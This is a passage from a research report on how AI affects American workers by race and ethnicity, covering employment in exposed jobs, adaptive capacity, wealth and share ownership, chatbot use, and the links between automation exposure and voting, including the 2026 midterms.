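| Anthropic's combined score | –0.05 (0.05) | –0.06 (0.18) | –0.07 (0.09) |
| Combined score, reweighted | +0.03 (0.05) | –0.08 (0.15) | –0.08 (0.11) |

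The estimate for Black workers is lower than for White workers on all five scores, and three times as large on consumer use of Claude. But the difference is more than twice its standard error only for consumer Claude and Copilot, by a rough calculation that treats the two estimates as independent. On the combined score the difference is almost zero, and after reweighting none of the three groups shows a significant change.

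These data end in 2024, so the federal job cuts and the retreat from diversity programmes in 2025 cannot explain the difference, but uneven recovery from the pandemic could. On most of the exposure scores, exposed and unexposed occupations were already following different trends before ChatGPT was released. Yin and Ogut add that their method cannot separate a difference in AI's effect on a group from poor representation of that group in Claude's logs. Occupations with many Black workers are underrepresented in those logs, so the scores are least reliable for these occupations.

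The table is therefore a reason to investigate whether AI has hurt Black workers more than White workers in similarly exposed jobs, but it does not show that AI has done so.

### Is AI behind Black women's job losses?

Some press coverage has blamed AI for Black women's job losses in 2025. This is plausible because many Black women do clerical work that AI can automate, and because young women's employment fell more steeply than young men's in the payroll study.

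The details fit federal job cuts better than AI automation. The losses fell heavily on graduates and public-sector workers, groups the Economic Policy Institute describes as having relatively secure jobs. But in the payroll study, firms reduced hiring of people in their early twenties, and experienced workers in exposed jobs did not fall behind. Black women's overall employment rate was the same in early 2026 as a year earlier.

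Yin and Ogut give no separate estimate for Black women. Using the consumer Claude score, they estimate that employment fell by 0.13 points for women of all races and 0.31 points for men.

AI may still have kept some young Black women from getting a first office job. This would barely show up in figures for all Black women, most of whom are much older. The evidence therefore does not prove that AI was a main cause, but it does not rule out that AI contributed.

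### What data would settle the question

A good test would compare four groups of private-sector workers aged 22 to 25, using the growth in each group's employment since 2022:

$$D = (B_{\text{exposed}} - B_{\text{unexposed}}) - (W_{\text{exposed}} - W_{\text{unexposed}})$$

Here $B$ and $W$ stand for Black and White workers. Suppose Black employment fell by 15% in exposed jobs and grew by 8% in others, while White employment fell by 10% in exposed jobs and grew by 10% in others. Then $D$ is –23 minus –20, or –3 points, so employment in exposed jobs fell 3 points further behind other jobs for Black workers than for White workers. The subtraction removes any effect that is equal for all young workers in exposed jobs, and any that is equal for Black workers in every job.

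Comparing jobs that are more and less exposed to AI would not separate the effect of AI from the effect of ending diversity programmes if those programmes mainly covered office jobs, which are also the more exposed ones. Separating the two would require knowing when each employer adopted AI and when it dropped its programme. The change in the overall racial gap would also depend on how many people in each group hold exposed jobs.

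No data source discussed here has everything this test needs. The payroll study has monthly records by age and occupation, but no published results by race and no way to identify employers. The Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate, records race and occupation but reaches too few young workers in each occupation. The American Community Survey is large enough but annual, and the Census Bureau changed how it estimates immigration for the 2024 survey. The bureau advises users to compare rates, not totals, which is especially important for Hispanic and Asian workers because many are immigrants.

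None of these sources captures people whom AI keeps from getting a first job. Someone who has never worked has no occupation to record, so researchers would have to classify new entrants by what they studied or the jobs they applied for.

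## Who recovers from a lost job and who shares the gains

Even if every group lost the same share of its jobs to AI, the gaps between groups could widen. Workers in one group may take longer to find comparable work after a layoff, and another group may get more of the pay and profits that AI brings. The evidence of unequal recovery is stronger because it includes randomised hiring experiments and large differences in savings. The clearest evidence of unequal gains concerns who owns company shares, and little is known about who earns more by using AI.

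### An index of adaptive capacity

Adaptive capacity is a worker's ability to find comparable work after losing a job. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, estimated it for 356 American occupations that employ 95.9% of the workforce. They combined four characteristics that affect how well displaced workers recover:

- savings, meaning the median liquid wealth of the occupation's workers, which leaves out homes, vehicles and businesses and subtracts unsecured debt
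- skills, meaning how closely the occupation's skills match those of other jobs
- location, meaning how many jobs per square mile there are in the areas where its workers are based
- age, meaning the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score

For skills, they compared each occupation $i$ with every other occupation $j$:

$$T_i = \frac{\sum_j n_j\,(1 + g_j)\,s_{ij}}{\sum_j n_j\,(1 + g_j)}$$

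Here $n_j$ is the number of jobs in occupation $j$, $g_j$ is its projected growth from 2024 to 2034, and $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between the two sets of skills. Suppose there are only two other occupations, with a million jobs each. One has a similarity of 0.9 but will shrink by 10%, and the other has a similarity of 0.5 and will grow by 10%. The score is (0.9 × 0.9 + 1.1 × 0.5) / 2, or 0.68. It would be 0.70 without the growth projections, which lower it because the better match is shrinking.

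Manning and Aguirre then put the four measures on a common scale, averaged them with equal weight and ranked occupations by the average. An occupation with a score of 22 has more adaptive capacity than the occupations of 22% of American workers. They compared this ranking with the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues, giving half weight to tasks that need extra software.

| Occupation | Exposure | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
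|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 0.59 | 14 | 1.7 million |
| General office clerks | 0.50 | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Medical secretaries | 0.62 | 23 | 0.8 million |
| Financial and investment analysts | 0.50 | 99 | 0.3 million |
| Marketing managers | 0.60 | 100 | 0.4 million |

Office clerks and financial analysts are equally exposed to AI, but the analysts rank near the top in adaptive capacity and the clerks near the bottom. Across all occupations, more exposed workers tend to have more adaptive capacity (a correlation of 0.50), and savings are the part of the adaptive capacity index most closely linked to exposure.

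The most exposed quarter of jobs employs 37.1 million people. Of these, 26.5 million work in occupations with above-average adaptive capacity, and 6.1 million in occupations in the lowest quarter for adaptive capacity. Women make up 86% of the 6.1 million, according to *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). All 6.1 million work in ten occupations, and the three kinds of clerical worker in the table account for about 5 million of them.

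The main pattern held when Manning and Aguirre built the index in other ways, although the scores for individual occupations are less reliable. A larger problem is that the underlying studies mostly followed people who lost jobs while similar jobs remained available. If AI reduces many kinds of clerical work at once, a payroll clerk who is laid off gains little from being able to do billing work.

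### What the index leaves out about race

Manning and Aguirre built the index by occupation and did not include race. A Black secretary and a White secretary therefore get the same score even if one has far more savings. Averaging the scores over each racial group would show only which jobs its members hold.

In an index for individuals, racial differences would work in opposite directions. White Americans are older on average than Black and Hispanic Americans and less likely to live in large metropolitan areas, so the age and location measures would tend to favour Black and Hispanic workers, while savings would favour White and Asian workers. With equal weights, being half a standard deviation better placed on both age and location would offset having savings one standard deviation lower. But a young worker in a big city still needs money to live on while looking for a job, so equal weights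 may understate the importance of savings.

Savings differ greatly by race. *The Median Wealth of Black U.S. Households Has Fallen by a Quarter* (DeSilver, 2026) reports figures on this from the Federal Reserve's survey of family finances, conducted every three years.

| Household | Median wealth, 2022 | Median wealth, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | $586,600 | $677,600 | +16% |
| White | $311,900 | $332,100 | +6% |
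| Hispanic | $67,400 | $79,600 | +18% |
| Black | $49,100 | $36,800 | –25% |

The typical White household had nine times the wealth of the typical Black household in 2025, up from about six times in 2022. Wealth means everything a household owns, including its home, minus its debts. Because a home is hard to turn into cash quickly, wealth is only a rough guide to the liquid savings in the index. The fall in Black wealth may partly reverse an unusual jump after 2019, when the median for Black households was $30,600.

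Black families' median income also fell between the 2022 and 2025 rounds of the same survey, according to the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026). Asian families' median income fell too, while the median across all families rose by 7%. A separate survey, summarised in Fed Communities' *Economic Well-Being of US Households in 2025*, found that 73% of adults were at least "doing okay financially", about the same share as before, but the share fell among Black adults.

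Savings give people time to look for work. Suppose two clerks lose their jobs, and each needs $3,000 a month and receives $1,500 in unemployment benefits. If one has $12,000 in savings and the other has $2,000, the first can search for eight months, while the second will run out of money in about six weeks.

It is less clear that a longer search leads to better pay. Most of the studies Manning and Aguirre review find that severance pay or longer unemployment benefits raise wages in the next job only slightly, if at all. There is more consistent evidence that cash helps displaced workers get permanent jobs. Low savings therefore make job loss harder on Black and Hispanic families, but may explain little of any gap in their later wages.

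### Length of unemployment and pay afterwards

Before the pandemic, the Bureau of Labor Statistics regularly reported that unemployed Black and Asian workers had been looking for work longer than unemployed White and Hispanic workers. A long search can mean that a worker has trouble finding a job or can afford to wait, and being able to wait may partly explain the longer searches among Asian workers. The figures leave out anyone who has stopped looking.

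Discrimination in hiring probably lengthens Black workers' job searches. In the audit by Braun and colleagues, Black men received 13% fewer callbacks than White men with equivalent résumés, so they would need about 15% more applications to get as many callbacks. If search time rises in proportion, a 20-week search would take 23 weeks. The fictitious applicants were new graduates, however, and employers may treat an office clerk with 30 years of experience differently.

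The audit also suggests that discrimination depends on which jobs a displaced worker applies for. The callback gap for Black men was three times as large in management as in office and administrative support. A Black secretary may therefore face less discrimination when applying for another office job than for a management job, but AI may be reducing the number of office jobs.

Evidence on work and pay after job loss is mixed. Non-White workers recovered less well than White workers from job losses caused by robots in Lerch's study, but Black workers recovered better than White workers from those caused by Chinese imports in the study by Kahn and colleagues. Imports may have left more other jobs nearby than robots did. If so, recovery from AI will depend heavily on how many other jobs are available.

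Studies disagree on whether better-educated workers lose more pay after a layoff. Manning and Aguirre cite an American study by Braga, in which displaced graduates lost about 20% of their wages and people without a high school diploma lost 3%. Graduates lost more because more of their pay depended on training specific to their old employer. Asian and White workers, who are more likely to have degrees, could therefore lose a larger share of their pay and still earn more than others. But research in Sweden by Athey and colleagues found smaller losses among better-educated workers.

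### Moving away from lost jobs

Some workers recover by moving to an area with more jobs, but the index does not measure these moves. In *Automation and Local Labour Markets*, Chopra and Mukherji (2025) compared how immigrants and natives without much education responded to robots in the United States between 1990 and 2015. Each additional robot per thousand workers reduced the growth of an area's low-skilled immigrant population by 5.49 percentage points, compared with 1.04 points for low-skilled natives. More immigrants left these areas, and fewer arrived from other parts of the country.

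This movement also protected some native workers' pay, because fewer people competed with them for the remaining jobs. Natives' wages fell by 0.07 percentage points less in areas with a typical share of low-skilled immigrants than in areas with a low share. Natives' overall employment fell by about the same amount in both.

Moving may help less if AI replaces office workers. Robots were concentrated in certain industrial areas, but clerical jobs exist almost everywhere. Manning and Aguirre calculated that in nine-tenths of 927 urban areas, between 3.1% and 5.2% of workers had both a highly exposed job and low adaptive capacity. A secretary who moves to another city will therefore probably find AI affecting the same kind of work there.

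### Few direct routes into growing jobs

McKinsey's projections suggest that 11 million displaced workers may have to change occupation. Ramírez and colleagues rated possible moves from shrinking to growing occupations on demand for the new job, overlap in skills, pay, and the time needed to obtain legally required credentials. Only about one in seven of these workers, or roughly 1.5 million people, has a direct pathway, which requires little retraining and no pay cut. Almost half have only what the report calls an unpaved pathway, with large skill gaps, lower pay or additional credentials to obtain.

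Low-paid workers have the fewest direct routes. Gioino reports that about 10% of workers earning less than $38,000 a year have a direct route, compared with almost 40% of those in the top pay bracket. These figures are by pay rather than race, but Black and Latino workers are more likely than White workers to need a new occupation and tend to earn less, so they probably have fewer direct routes.

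More than 70% of the shrinking employment is in the two lowest-paid fifths of jobs, while about 60% of the growing employment is in the two highest-paid fifths. Roughly 85% of growing jobs require a credential such as a degree or licence. Employers could drop some of these requirements, but changing those set by law usually takes government action.

An earlier McKinsey report, described in Work Shift's *AI may narrow gateways to the middle class for Black workers*, identified "gateway" jobs that value experience over degrees and can lead to better-paid "target" jobs. About 74% of Black workers have no college degree, but one in eight moved into a gateway or target job within five years. McKinsey expected generative AI to threaten many of these jobs, such as office supervisor. Black workers could then lose a path to better jobs even if AI did not replace them in their current jobs.

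*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes a working paper on displaced workers in training programmes. Training raised the earnings of workers from AI-exposed jobs, but by 25% less than for workers from less exposed jobs. Exposed workers who trained for AI-intensive occupations gained 29% less than those who chose more general training. Most of the gains came from years when employers were short of staff, so training may raise earnings less when hiring is weak. The results are not broken down by race.

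### Who uses AI, and for what

Black and Hispanic Americans do not use AI much less than White Americans, according to a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults reported in *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, Pew Research Center). This contradicts the simple version of the digital divide, in which lower use causes these groups to miss some of AI's benefits.

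| Group | Use a chatbot daily | Ever use a chatbot | Use one at work (employed adults) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 47% | 70% | 60% |
| Hispanic | 26% | 49% | 37% |
| Black | 24% | 49% | 36% |
| White | 20% | 46% | 36% |

Asian Americans use chatbots far more than any other group, even after Pew adjusted for age, gender, income and education. Pew surveyed only English speakers among Asian Americans, so the figure may not apply to recent immigrants who don't speak English. The differences between the other three groups are small, and Black and Hispanic adults use chatbots at least as much as White adults.

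Much of this use is unrelated to work. For example, 15% of Black adults use chatbots for emotional support, compared with 7% of White adults, and 18% use them to get news, compared with 10%. These uses may be valuable, but they probably don't raise pay.

In Pew's survey, Black, Hispanic and White employees used chatbots at work at almost the same rate. This is a little surprising, because Kochhar found that White workers were more likely than Black or Hispanic workers to hold the most exposed jobs. Black and Hispanic workers may use AI more than White workers in similar jobs, though Pew did not compare people in the same occupation. The survey also counts someone who once asked a chatbot to correct an email the same as a programmer who uses one all day.

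Equal use would not guarantee equal training. Workers who pay for their own tools or learn alone may get less from AI than colleagues whose employers provide tools and training. Pew's figures do not show which workers have that support. Some organisations are trying to provide it. *Some in NY fret about being hit by the AI bus* (Higgins, 2026) describes a Latino AI Summit in Manhattan, where dozens of mostly Latino and Black people learned about AI tools and how AI is changing work. Such events can help those who attend but are too small to change a city's racial pay gap.

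Pay depends on whether employers share the gains from faster work. In the payroll records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, base pay has changed little since ChatGPT appeared, so workers who use AI, whatever their group, may have received little of the benefit so far. Those records leave out bonuses and company shares, which could still be widening pay gaps.

### Does AI narrow skill gaps within a job?

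AI could help minority workers if it helps less experienced workers most. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer support agents. An AI assistant that suggested replies helped the agents resolve about 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained much more, while the best agents gained little.

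An invented example shows how this could narrow a racial gap in productivity. Experienced agents resolve 3 problems an hour and novices resolve 2. Novices are 30% of group A and 50% of group B, so the groups average 2.7 and 2.5 problems an hour. If AI raises novices to 2.6 and leaves experienced agents unchanged, the averages become 2.88 and 2.80, and the gap falls from 0.20 to 0.08.

AI does not always help weaker performers most. In an experiment in Kenya, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners an AI adviser. Owners whose businesses had been doing well earned more, while those who had been struggling did worse. Customer support agents see many similar problems, so they can easily use a good suggested reply. Business owners have to judge which advice to follow, and stronger owners may be better at that.

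Neither study compared racial groups, so the benefit for minority workers is inferred from their experience or skill. Any such benefit would also reach only workers who already have the job. American payroll records show that firms have reduced hiring of young workers in exposed occupations, so AI may help novices who get hired but also reduce how many do.

Many pay gaps would also remain largely in place even if gaps between workers in the same job shrank. An AI assistant that helps an immigrant clerk catch up with other clerks does not help her become a manager. In the nine countries studied by Hermansen and colleagues, about three-quarters of the immigrant pay gap came from immigrants working in lower-paid jobs.

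### Who works in and owns the industries that profit

Private investment in AI reached nearly $345 billion worldwide in 2025. McKinsey expects a few fields, such as AI software, semiconductors, robotics and biotechnology, to attract most of the investment in AI over the next two decades, along with the jobs and wealth it creates. According to Gioino, White workers are 30% to 50% more likely than Black and Latino workers to be employed in such fields. Workers outside these fields could still benefit from cheaper services, or from building and running data centres, but they are less likely to receive shares in a fast-growing company.

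Share ownership differs even more by race and ethnicity. In 2022, 66% of White families owned shares directly or through funds and retirement accounts, compared with 39% of Black families and 28% of Hispanic families, according to the Pew Research Center. Among families that owned shares, the median holding was $67,800 for White families, $24,500 for Hispanic families and $16,500 for Black families.

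The value of American households' shares rose 18% in 2025, to $67.77 trillion, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). The same rise on 2022 median holdings would be worth about $12,200 to a White family with shares, $4,400 to a Hispanic one and $3,000 to a Black one. Families without shares would gain nothing. These figures are only illustrative, because holdings have changed since 2022 and AI accounts for only part of the rise in share prices.

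Ordinary savers may have had no access to some of the largest gains. Anthropic, for example, scheduled its first public sale of shares for November 2026. Until then, most of the increase in its value went to its founders, employees and private investors.

Fortune (2024) reported a McKinsey forecast that AI could add about $43 billion a year to the wealth gap between Black and White households. That is about $2,400 a year for each of the roughly 18 million Black households. The existing gap between the typical White and Black household is about $295,000, so AI would widen it by less than 1% a year.

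A group with low share ownership does not always fall further behind in relative terms. Hispanic families were the least likely to own shares in 2022, but their median wealth grew faster than that of White households over the next three years. The gap in median wealth still grew by $8,000, because White households started with more than four times as much.

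## How workers exposed to automation vote

Automation can change how people vote as well as what they earn. Most of the evidence comes from Western Europe, where workers exposed to industrial robots became more likely to vote for radical-right parties. These parties want tighter borders and oppose ethnic diversity, so automation that displaces majority workers can also harm minorities. Most studies find that workers exposed to AI have not reacted this way so far, apparently because many expect to gain from it. Little is known about how minority workers vote after automation, because the main studies do not report results for them.

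### Robots and the radical right

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voters in 13 Western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They first had to estimate how exposed each voter was to robots. A voter's current job is a poor measure of this because automation may already have affected which job they hold. For example, a young man may deliver parcels because robots now do the welding at the local car factory where he would once have worked.

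Anelli and colleagues therefore estimated which jobs each person would probably have held before robots spread. In simplified form, the exposure of person $i$ in country $c$ and year $t$ is:

$$E_{i,c,t} = R_{c,t} \times \sum_o p_{i,o} \times a_o$$

Here $p_{i,o}$ is the chance that someone of person $i$'s age, sex, education and region would once have worked in occupation $o$. The score $a_o$ measures how easily machines can do that occupation's work, and $R_{c,t}$ is the pace of robot adoption.

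For example, a man with little schooling might have had a 40% chance of operating machines (score 0.8), a 30% chance of driving (0.5) and a 30% chance of working in a shop (0.2). Weighting each score by its chance gives him a sum of 0.53. A graduate with chances of 10%, 10% and 80% for the same jobs has a sum of 0.29, which is 0.24 lower. If robots spread at a rate of 1 in one country and 2 in another, the gap in exposure between the two people is 0.24 in the first and 0.48 in the second. Comparing countries in this way helps to separate the effect of robots from other reasons why men with little schooling might favour the radical right, since those reasons need not be stronger where robots spread faster.

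Exposure to automation raised the probability of voting for a radical-right party by 2.8 percentage points from a baseline of 4.8%, according to Inkstick Media's *The Italian Job*, although the article does not specify which levels of exposure the figure compares. Bocconi University, where the three researchers work, reports that someone at the 75th percentile of exposure was 3.5 points more likely to vote for the radical right than someone at the 25th percentile. In the North region of France in 2002, where exposure varied widely, the gap between the most and least exposed people reached 6.5 points.

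People more exposed to automation were also less likely to have a permanent contract, viewed the economy more negatively, and were less satisfied with their government and with democracy. People who are dissatisfied with democracy may trust AI regulators less.

Left-wing parties, which usually promise to help people who lose work, gained much less. The effect on the radical left was about a third as large as on the radical right. In *We Were The Robots*, an earlier version covering 14 countries, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019) found no gain for the left as a whole and some signs of losses for its mainstream parties. They suggest that voters no longer believed promises of redistribution after years of tight budgets and increasingly similar mainstream parties. Automation may also have weakened the unions that once connected factory workers to the left. The researchers were collecting data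 on union membership to test this, according to PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*.

### Why exposed workers turned to the radical right

Economic loss is the simplest explanation, and the finding on permanent contracts supports it. But *The "Losers Of Automation"*, a study of European survey data, found that radical-right voting rose with the risk of automation among people who said they were coping on their present income. Those in hardship were more likely to become politically apathetic, according to a summary by IFOW, a British research institute that studies work. This suggests that fear of economic decline influences voting more than decline itself, although IFOW notes that people's perceptions of their own risk are hard to measure.

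Loss of status could explain this pattern. A factory job gave many men without degrees a secure wage and a respected position, and service jobs often provide neither. Noam Gidron and Peter Hall found that less educated men's view of their own social standing fell between the late 1980s and 2014, and that people who placed themselves lower in society were more likely to support the radical right. These are correlations, and men's sense of their standing may also have fallen for reasons unrelated to automation, such as women's progress at work.

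An experiment by Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz offers evidence that people blame immigrants. Participants asked to propose layoffs at a company chose more immigrant workers when it was cutting jobs because of automation than when it was simply restructuring. The experiment did not measure voting, but it shows that automation itself can make people less willing to protect immigrants' jobs. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research and reports that workers tend to attribute their economic insecurity to trade and immigration rather than to machines.

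Anelli and colleagues found that people exposed to automation still voted for the radical right more often after the analysis adjusted for hostility to immigrants, perceived threats to status, traditional values and exposure to globalisation. So automation does not seem to affect votes only through blame or status. But the adjustment cannot show how much each explanation contributes, because if losing work makes someone hostile to immigrants, adjusting for that hostility removes part of the effect of losing work.

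### How majority workers' losses can harm minorities

A small rise in support can get a small party into parliament. Suppose a party has 4.8% support in a country like Germany, where a party normally needs 5% to enter parliament. If automation made half the voters 2.8 percentage points more likely to choose it, its support would rise by 1.4 points to 6.2%, and it would win seats. It could then demand laws in exchange for its votes in parliament. Larger parties might also copy its policies to win back voters.

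Denmark is an example of how this bargaining can work. Between 2001 and 2011, its governments relied on the parliamentary votes of the radical-right Danish People's Party, which never joined them, and tightened immigration rules. One new rule stopped most residents from bringing in a foreign spouse unless both partners were at least 24. Robots may not have been the reason for the party's success. Anelli and colleagues measured votes rather than laws, and many other things affect immigration policy.

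Such laws affect immigrants and their descendants whether or not they competed with a displaced worker for a job. Some would also have lost work to the same machines, as many non-White Americans did in Lerch's study. The layoff experiment suggests a more direct harm, because managers who react as the participants did would lay off immigrants first, even without a change in the law.

### Does exposure to AI have the same effect?

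AI reaches more graduates and office workers than robots did, and many of them expect it to help them. Lall (2026), in *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, combined survey data from Western Europe with experiments. Workers in more exposed occupations were more supportive of the mainstream right and less supportive of redistribution, the left and the populist right, which increasingly favours generous welfare. Lall argues that these workers expect AI to raise their income without making their jobs much less secure, so they see less need for government support. Well-paid office workers might favour the mainstream right anyway, so the experiments are better evidence for this explanation than the survey data.

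*How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* covers 26 European countries and reaches the opposite conclusion, that people in AI-exposed occupations were more likely to support the radical right, apparently because they blamed migration for their problems and trusted politicians less. It measured exposure by comparing the tasks in each occupation with the capabilities described in AI patents. Its data come from rounds 8 to 10 of the European Social Survey, mostly collected between 2016 and 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Most respondents could not have been reacting to chatbots, so the result may reflect earlier automation or other features of those occupations.

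Antoniades and colleagues found a third pattern in the United States. They measured the share of job vacancies in each county that were for AI jobs, and compared the presidential elections of 2020 and 2024. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, about 0.1 percentage points, raised the Democratic vote share by 3.4 points. The effect was about 5 points in Republican-leaning areas and 2 points in Democratic strongholds. Democrats still lost the 2024 election, so the result means only that they did better in counties with more AI hiring than they otherwise would have.

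Antoniades and colleagues give two reasons why AI hiring helped Democrats. Moderate voters rewarded the party in the White House for a stronger local economy, and AI jobs attracted graduates, who tend to vote Democratic. If the first reason explains most of the effect, AI hiring would help Republicans in a presidential election held while they are in office. The study measured where AI jobs grew, not which workers lost tasks to AI. White workers are overrepresented in fast-growing AI fields, so they would probably notice such gains sooner than Black and Latino workers.

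| Study | Technology and place | Parties that gained among exposed people or places |
|---|---|---|
| Anelli and colleagues | Robots, 13 Western European countries | Radical right, and to a lesser extent radical left |
| Lall | AI, Western Europe | Mainstream right |
| *How does AI automation impact workers’ political behaviour?* | AI, 26 European countries | Radical right |
| Antoniades and colleagues | AI hiring, United States | Democrats, who held the presidency |

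Whether workers expect to gain or lose may explain much of the disagreement. In *What is Work For?* (2026), a survey in four countries, workers who reported more exposure to AI in their own jobs viewed its wider effects more favourably. But older British workers who valued the community side of work and feared that AI would replace them were more supportive of redistribution. If AI starts to displace workers who now expect to benefit from it, their politics could change.

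### Why AI has not polarised voters

Until recently, political parties said little about AI and jobs, although voters worry about both. To find out why, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues ran an experiment in late 2024 with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026).

Before any prompting, only 24% of respondents knew that chatbots work by prediction, and 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. About 64% wanted politicians to intervene, and 45% were willing to sign a petition. This suggests that a party could win support by campaigning on the issue.

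The researchers randomly assigned other participants to read one of three fictitious political statements. The optimistic one promised growth and new jobs, the pessimistic one predicted job losses and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined both views. The table shows each statement's effect relative to the control group, which read nothing.

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses as a concern |
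|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | –2.6 points | –2.9 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +12.1 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | +5.5 points |

The statements changed opinions but did not make people more active. Reading the optimistic or balanced statement reduced willingness to sign a petition by about 3 points. The statements also brought opinions closer together, because the pessimistic one most affected people who had liked AI, and the optimistic one most affected people who had disliked it. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of another support AI. If a pessimistic statement lowers these figures to 70% and 18%, the gap falls from 60 points to 52.

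Politicians who want to rally their own side therefore gain little from raising the issue. Battiston and colleagues add that parties may hesitate to take a position while the effects of AI remain uncertain. *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) similarly suggests that voters' opinions may be unsettled because forecasts of which jobs are vulnerable differ widely.

The experiment is a limited guide to elections. About 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did so on the petition website. Reading one statement by a fictional politician also differs from months of campaigning by a familiar party, which can shape its supporters' opinions.

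Lower prices may also reduce opposition to AI. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues asked 6,000 Americans and Canadians to judge scenarios in which generative AI or offshoring (moving work abroad) changed both jobs and prices. The study was a conjoint experiment, meaning that the details of the scenarios varied at random. Participants were at least as sensitive to price changes as to job changes. They also preferred AI to offshoring, Democrats most strongly, while the views of Republicans and Canadians were more varied.

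The preference for AI over offshoring could be bad for a minority group that bears most of the job losses from AI. If AI makes insurance cheaper for everyone but displaces clerks in one group, most voters will notice only the lower price. However, Magistro and colleagues did not vary who lost the jobs, and public support for helping displaced workers may depend on which group they belong to. The preference could also help minorities, since a technology that provokes less anger may lead to less scapegoating. But it would not protect immigrants if workers blame them for job losses that AI caused.

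### What is missing on minority voters

These studies mostly describe majority voters. Anelli and colleagues built their exposure measure from age, sex, education and region, not ethnicity. A Frenchman whose parents came from Algeria therefore gets the same score as any other Frenchman of his age, education and region, even if discrimination would have kept him out of the better factory jobs. Immigrants without citizenship usually cannot vote in national elections. Most minority workers who lose their jobs are also unlikely to choose a party that opposes ethnic diversity, so the 2.8-point effect probably does not apply to them.

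Battiston and colleagues list age, gender, education, income, employment, industry and occupation as controls, but not race or ethnicity. A separate estimate for minorities might also have been too imprecise to use. In a country where minorities are a tenth of the population, the country's share of the sample would include about 380 minority respondents, or 95 for each statement and 95 for the control group. With so few, chance could easily produce a difference of 10 points, which would hide an effect of 3 points.

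Displaced minority workers might support parties that promise redistribution or protection from discrimination, or they might stop voting. People in actual hardship tend to become apathetic, Black and Hispanic Americans have fewer savings to fall back on, and robots pushed many displaced non-White Americans out of the workforce. These findings make lower turnout plausible, but they come from different studies and countries, and nobody has yet tested whether displacement lowers minority turnout through hardship and apathy. If turnout did fall, parties would have less reason to respond to minority workers' losses.

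There is even less evidence on protest. Anelli and colleagues studied votes and attitudes, and Battiston and colleagues studied petitions, so neither study would detect strikes or demonstrations by minority workers.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

The American midterm elections of November 2026 were the first in which AI was a prominent campaign issue. Democrats won both houses of Congress, but few people voted mainly because of AI. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that less than 0.5% of voters in a *New York Times*/Siena poll named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% called AI the country's most important problem. After the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan put AI last among the issues that drove votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

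Campaigns nevertheless spent money on the subject. Technology and AI ranked sixth among the topics of Democratic advertising, and the party's House campaign committee mentioned AI or data centres in its messages for almost half of the key races. Hashim and colleagues think AI mattered mainly by adding to other worries, including job losses, corruption and electricity bills.

Opposition was clearest on data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. The side opposed to development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, as voters approved 27 measures that restricted or criticised data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told a *Newsweek* webinar that Democrats and Republicans differed little in the areas that voted for restrictions. This fits the finding that AI does not divide voters neatly, though people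 may oppose a building near their homes for reasons unrelated to AI. Jobs also played some part in the opposition, since people in Buchanan's focus groups complained that "nobody actually works" in data centres.

Fear of losing work was strongest among people starting their careers. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard from young union members in Michigan who feared that AI would eliminate their chosen jobs after they had spent years training and gone into debt. He admitted that his side had no robust set of policies to offer them. He suggested job training and possible rules on AI-related layoffs, but it is hard to prove that AI caused a particular layoff.

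Analysts disagree about how much AI contributed to the result. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) argues that AI did not decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The polls on voters' top issues support Hashim, but they cannot rule out that AI had a smaller influence through the economy.

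There is more agreement that the election will affect AI policy. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale tells companies to expect more congressional oversight. Hashim expects a law with tough safety standards and mandatory tests for the most powerful models, and thinks strict liability for developers or a halt to new data centres is possible. None of these measures would directly help clerks who lose their jobs.

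Polls of voters by race do not show whether AI changed anyone's vote. In a survey of about 80,000 voters reported in PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about a third of Hispanic voters backed the Republican candidate for the House, compared with roughly four in ten who voted for Donald Trump in 2024. About seven in ten Hispanic voters thought Trump's policies had made the economy worse. Black voters also moved away from the Republicans, according to the Associated Press' *Democrats reversed Donald Trump's inroads with Hispanic, Black and young voters* (2026). Opposition to Trump and the cost of living explain these shifts more directly than AI does.

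Voters under 30 moved furthest toward the Democrats. About seven in ten chose a Democrat for the House, after splitting roughly evenly between Trump and Kamala Harris in 2024. They include the age group for which American firms have cut hiring in AI-exposed jobs, but they were also angrier than older people about the state of the country in general. Young Americans are more racially diverse than older ones, so part of the shift among Hispanic and Black voters may be a shift among the young.

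## Public support for help when the losers are a minority

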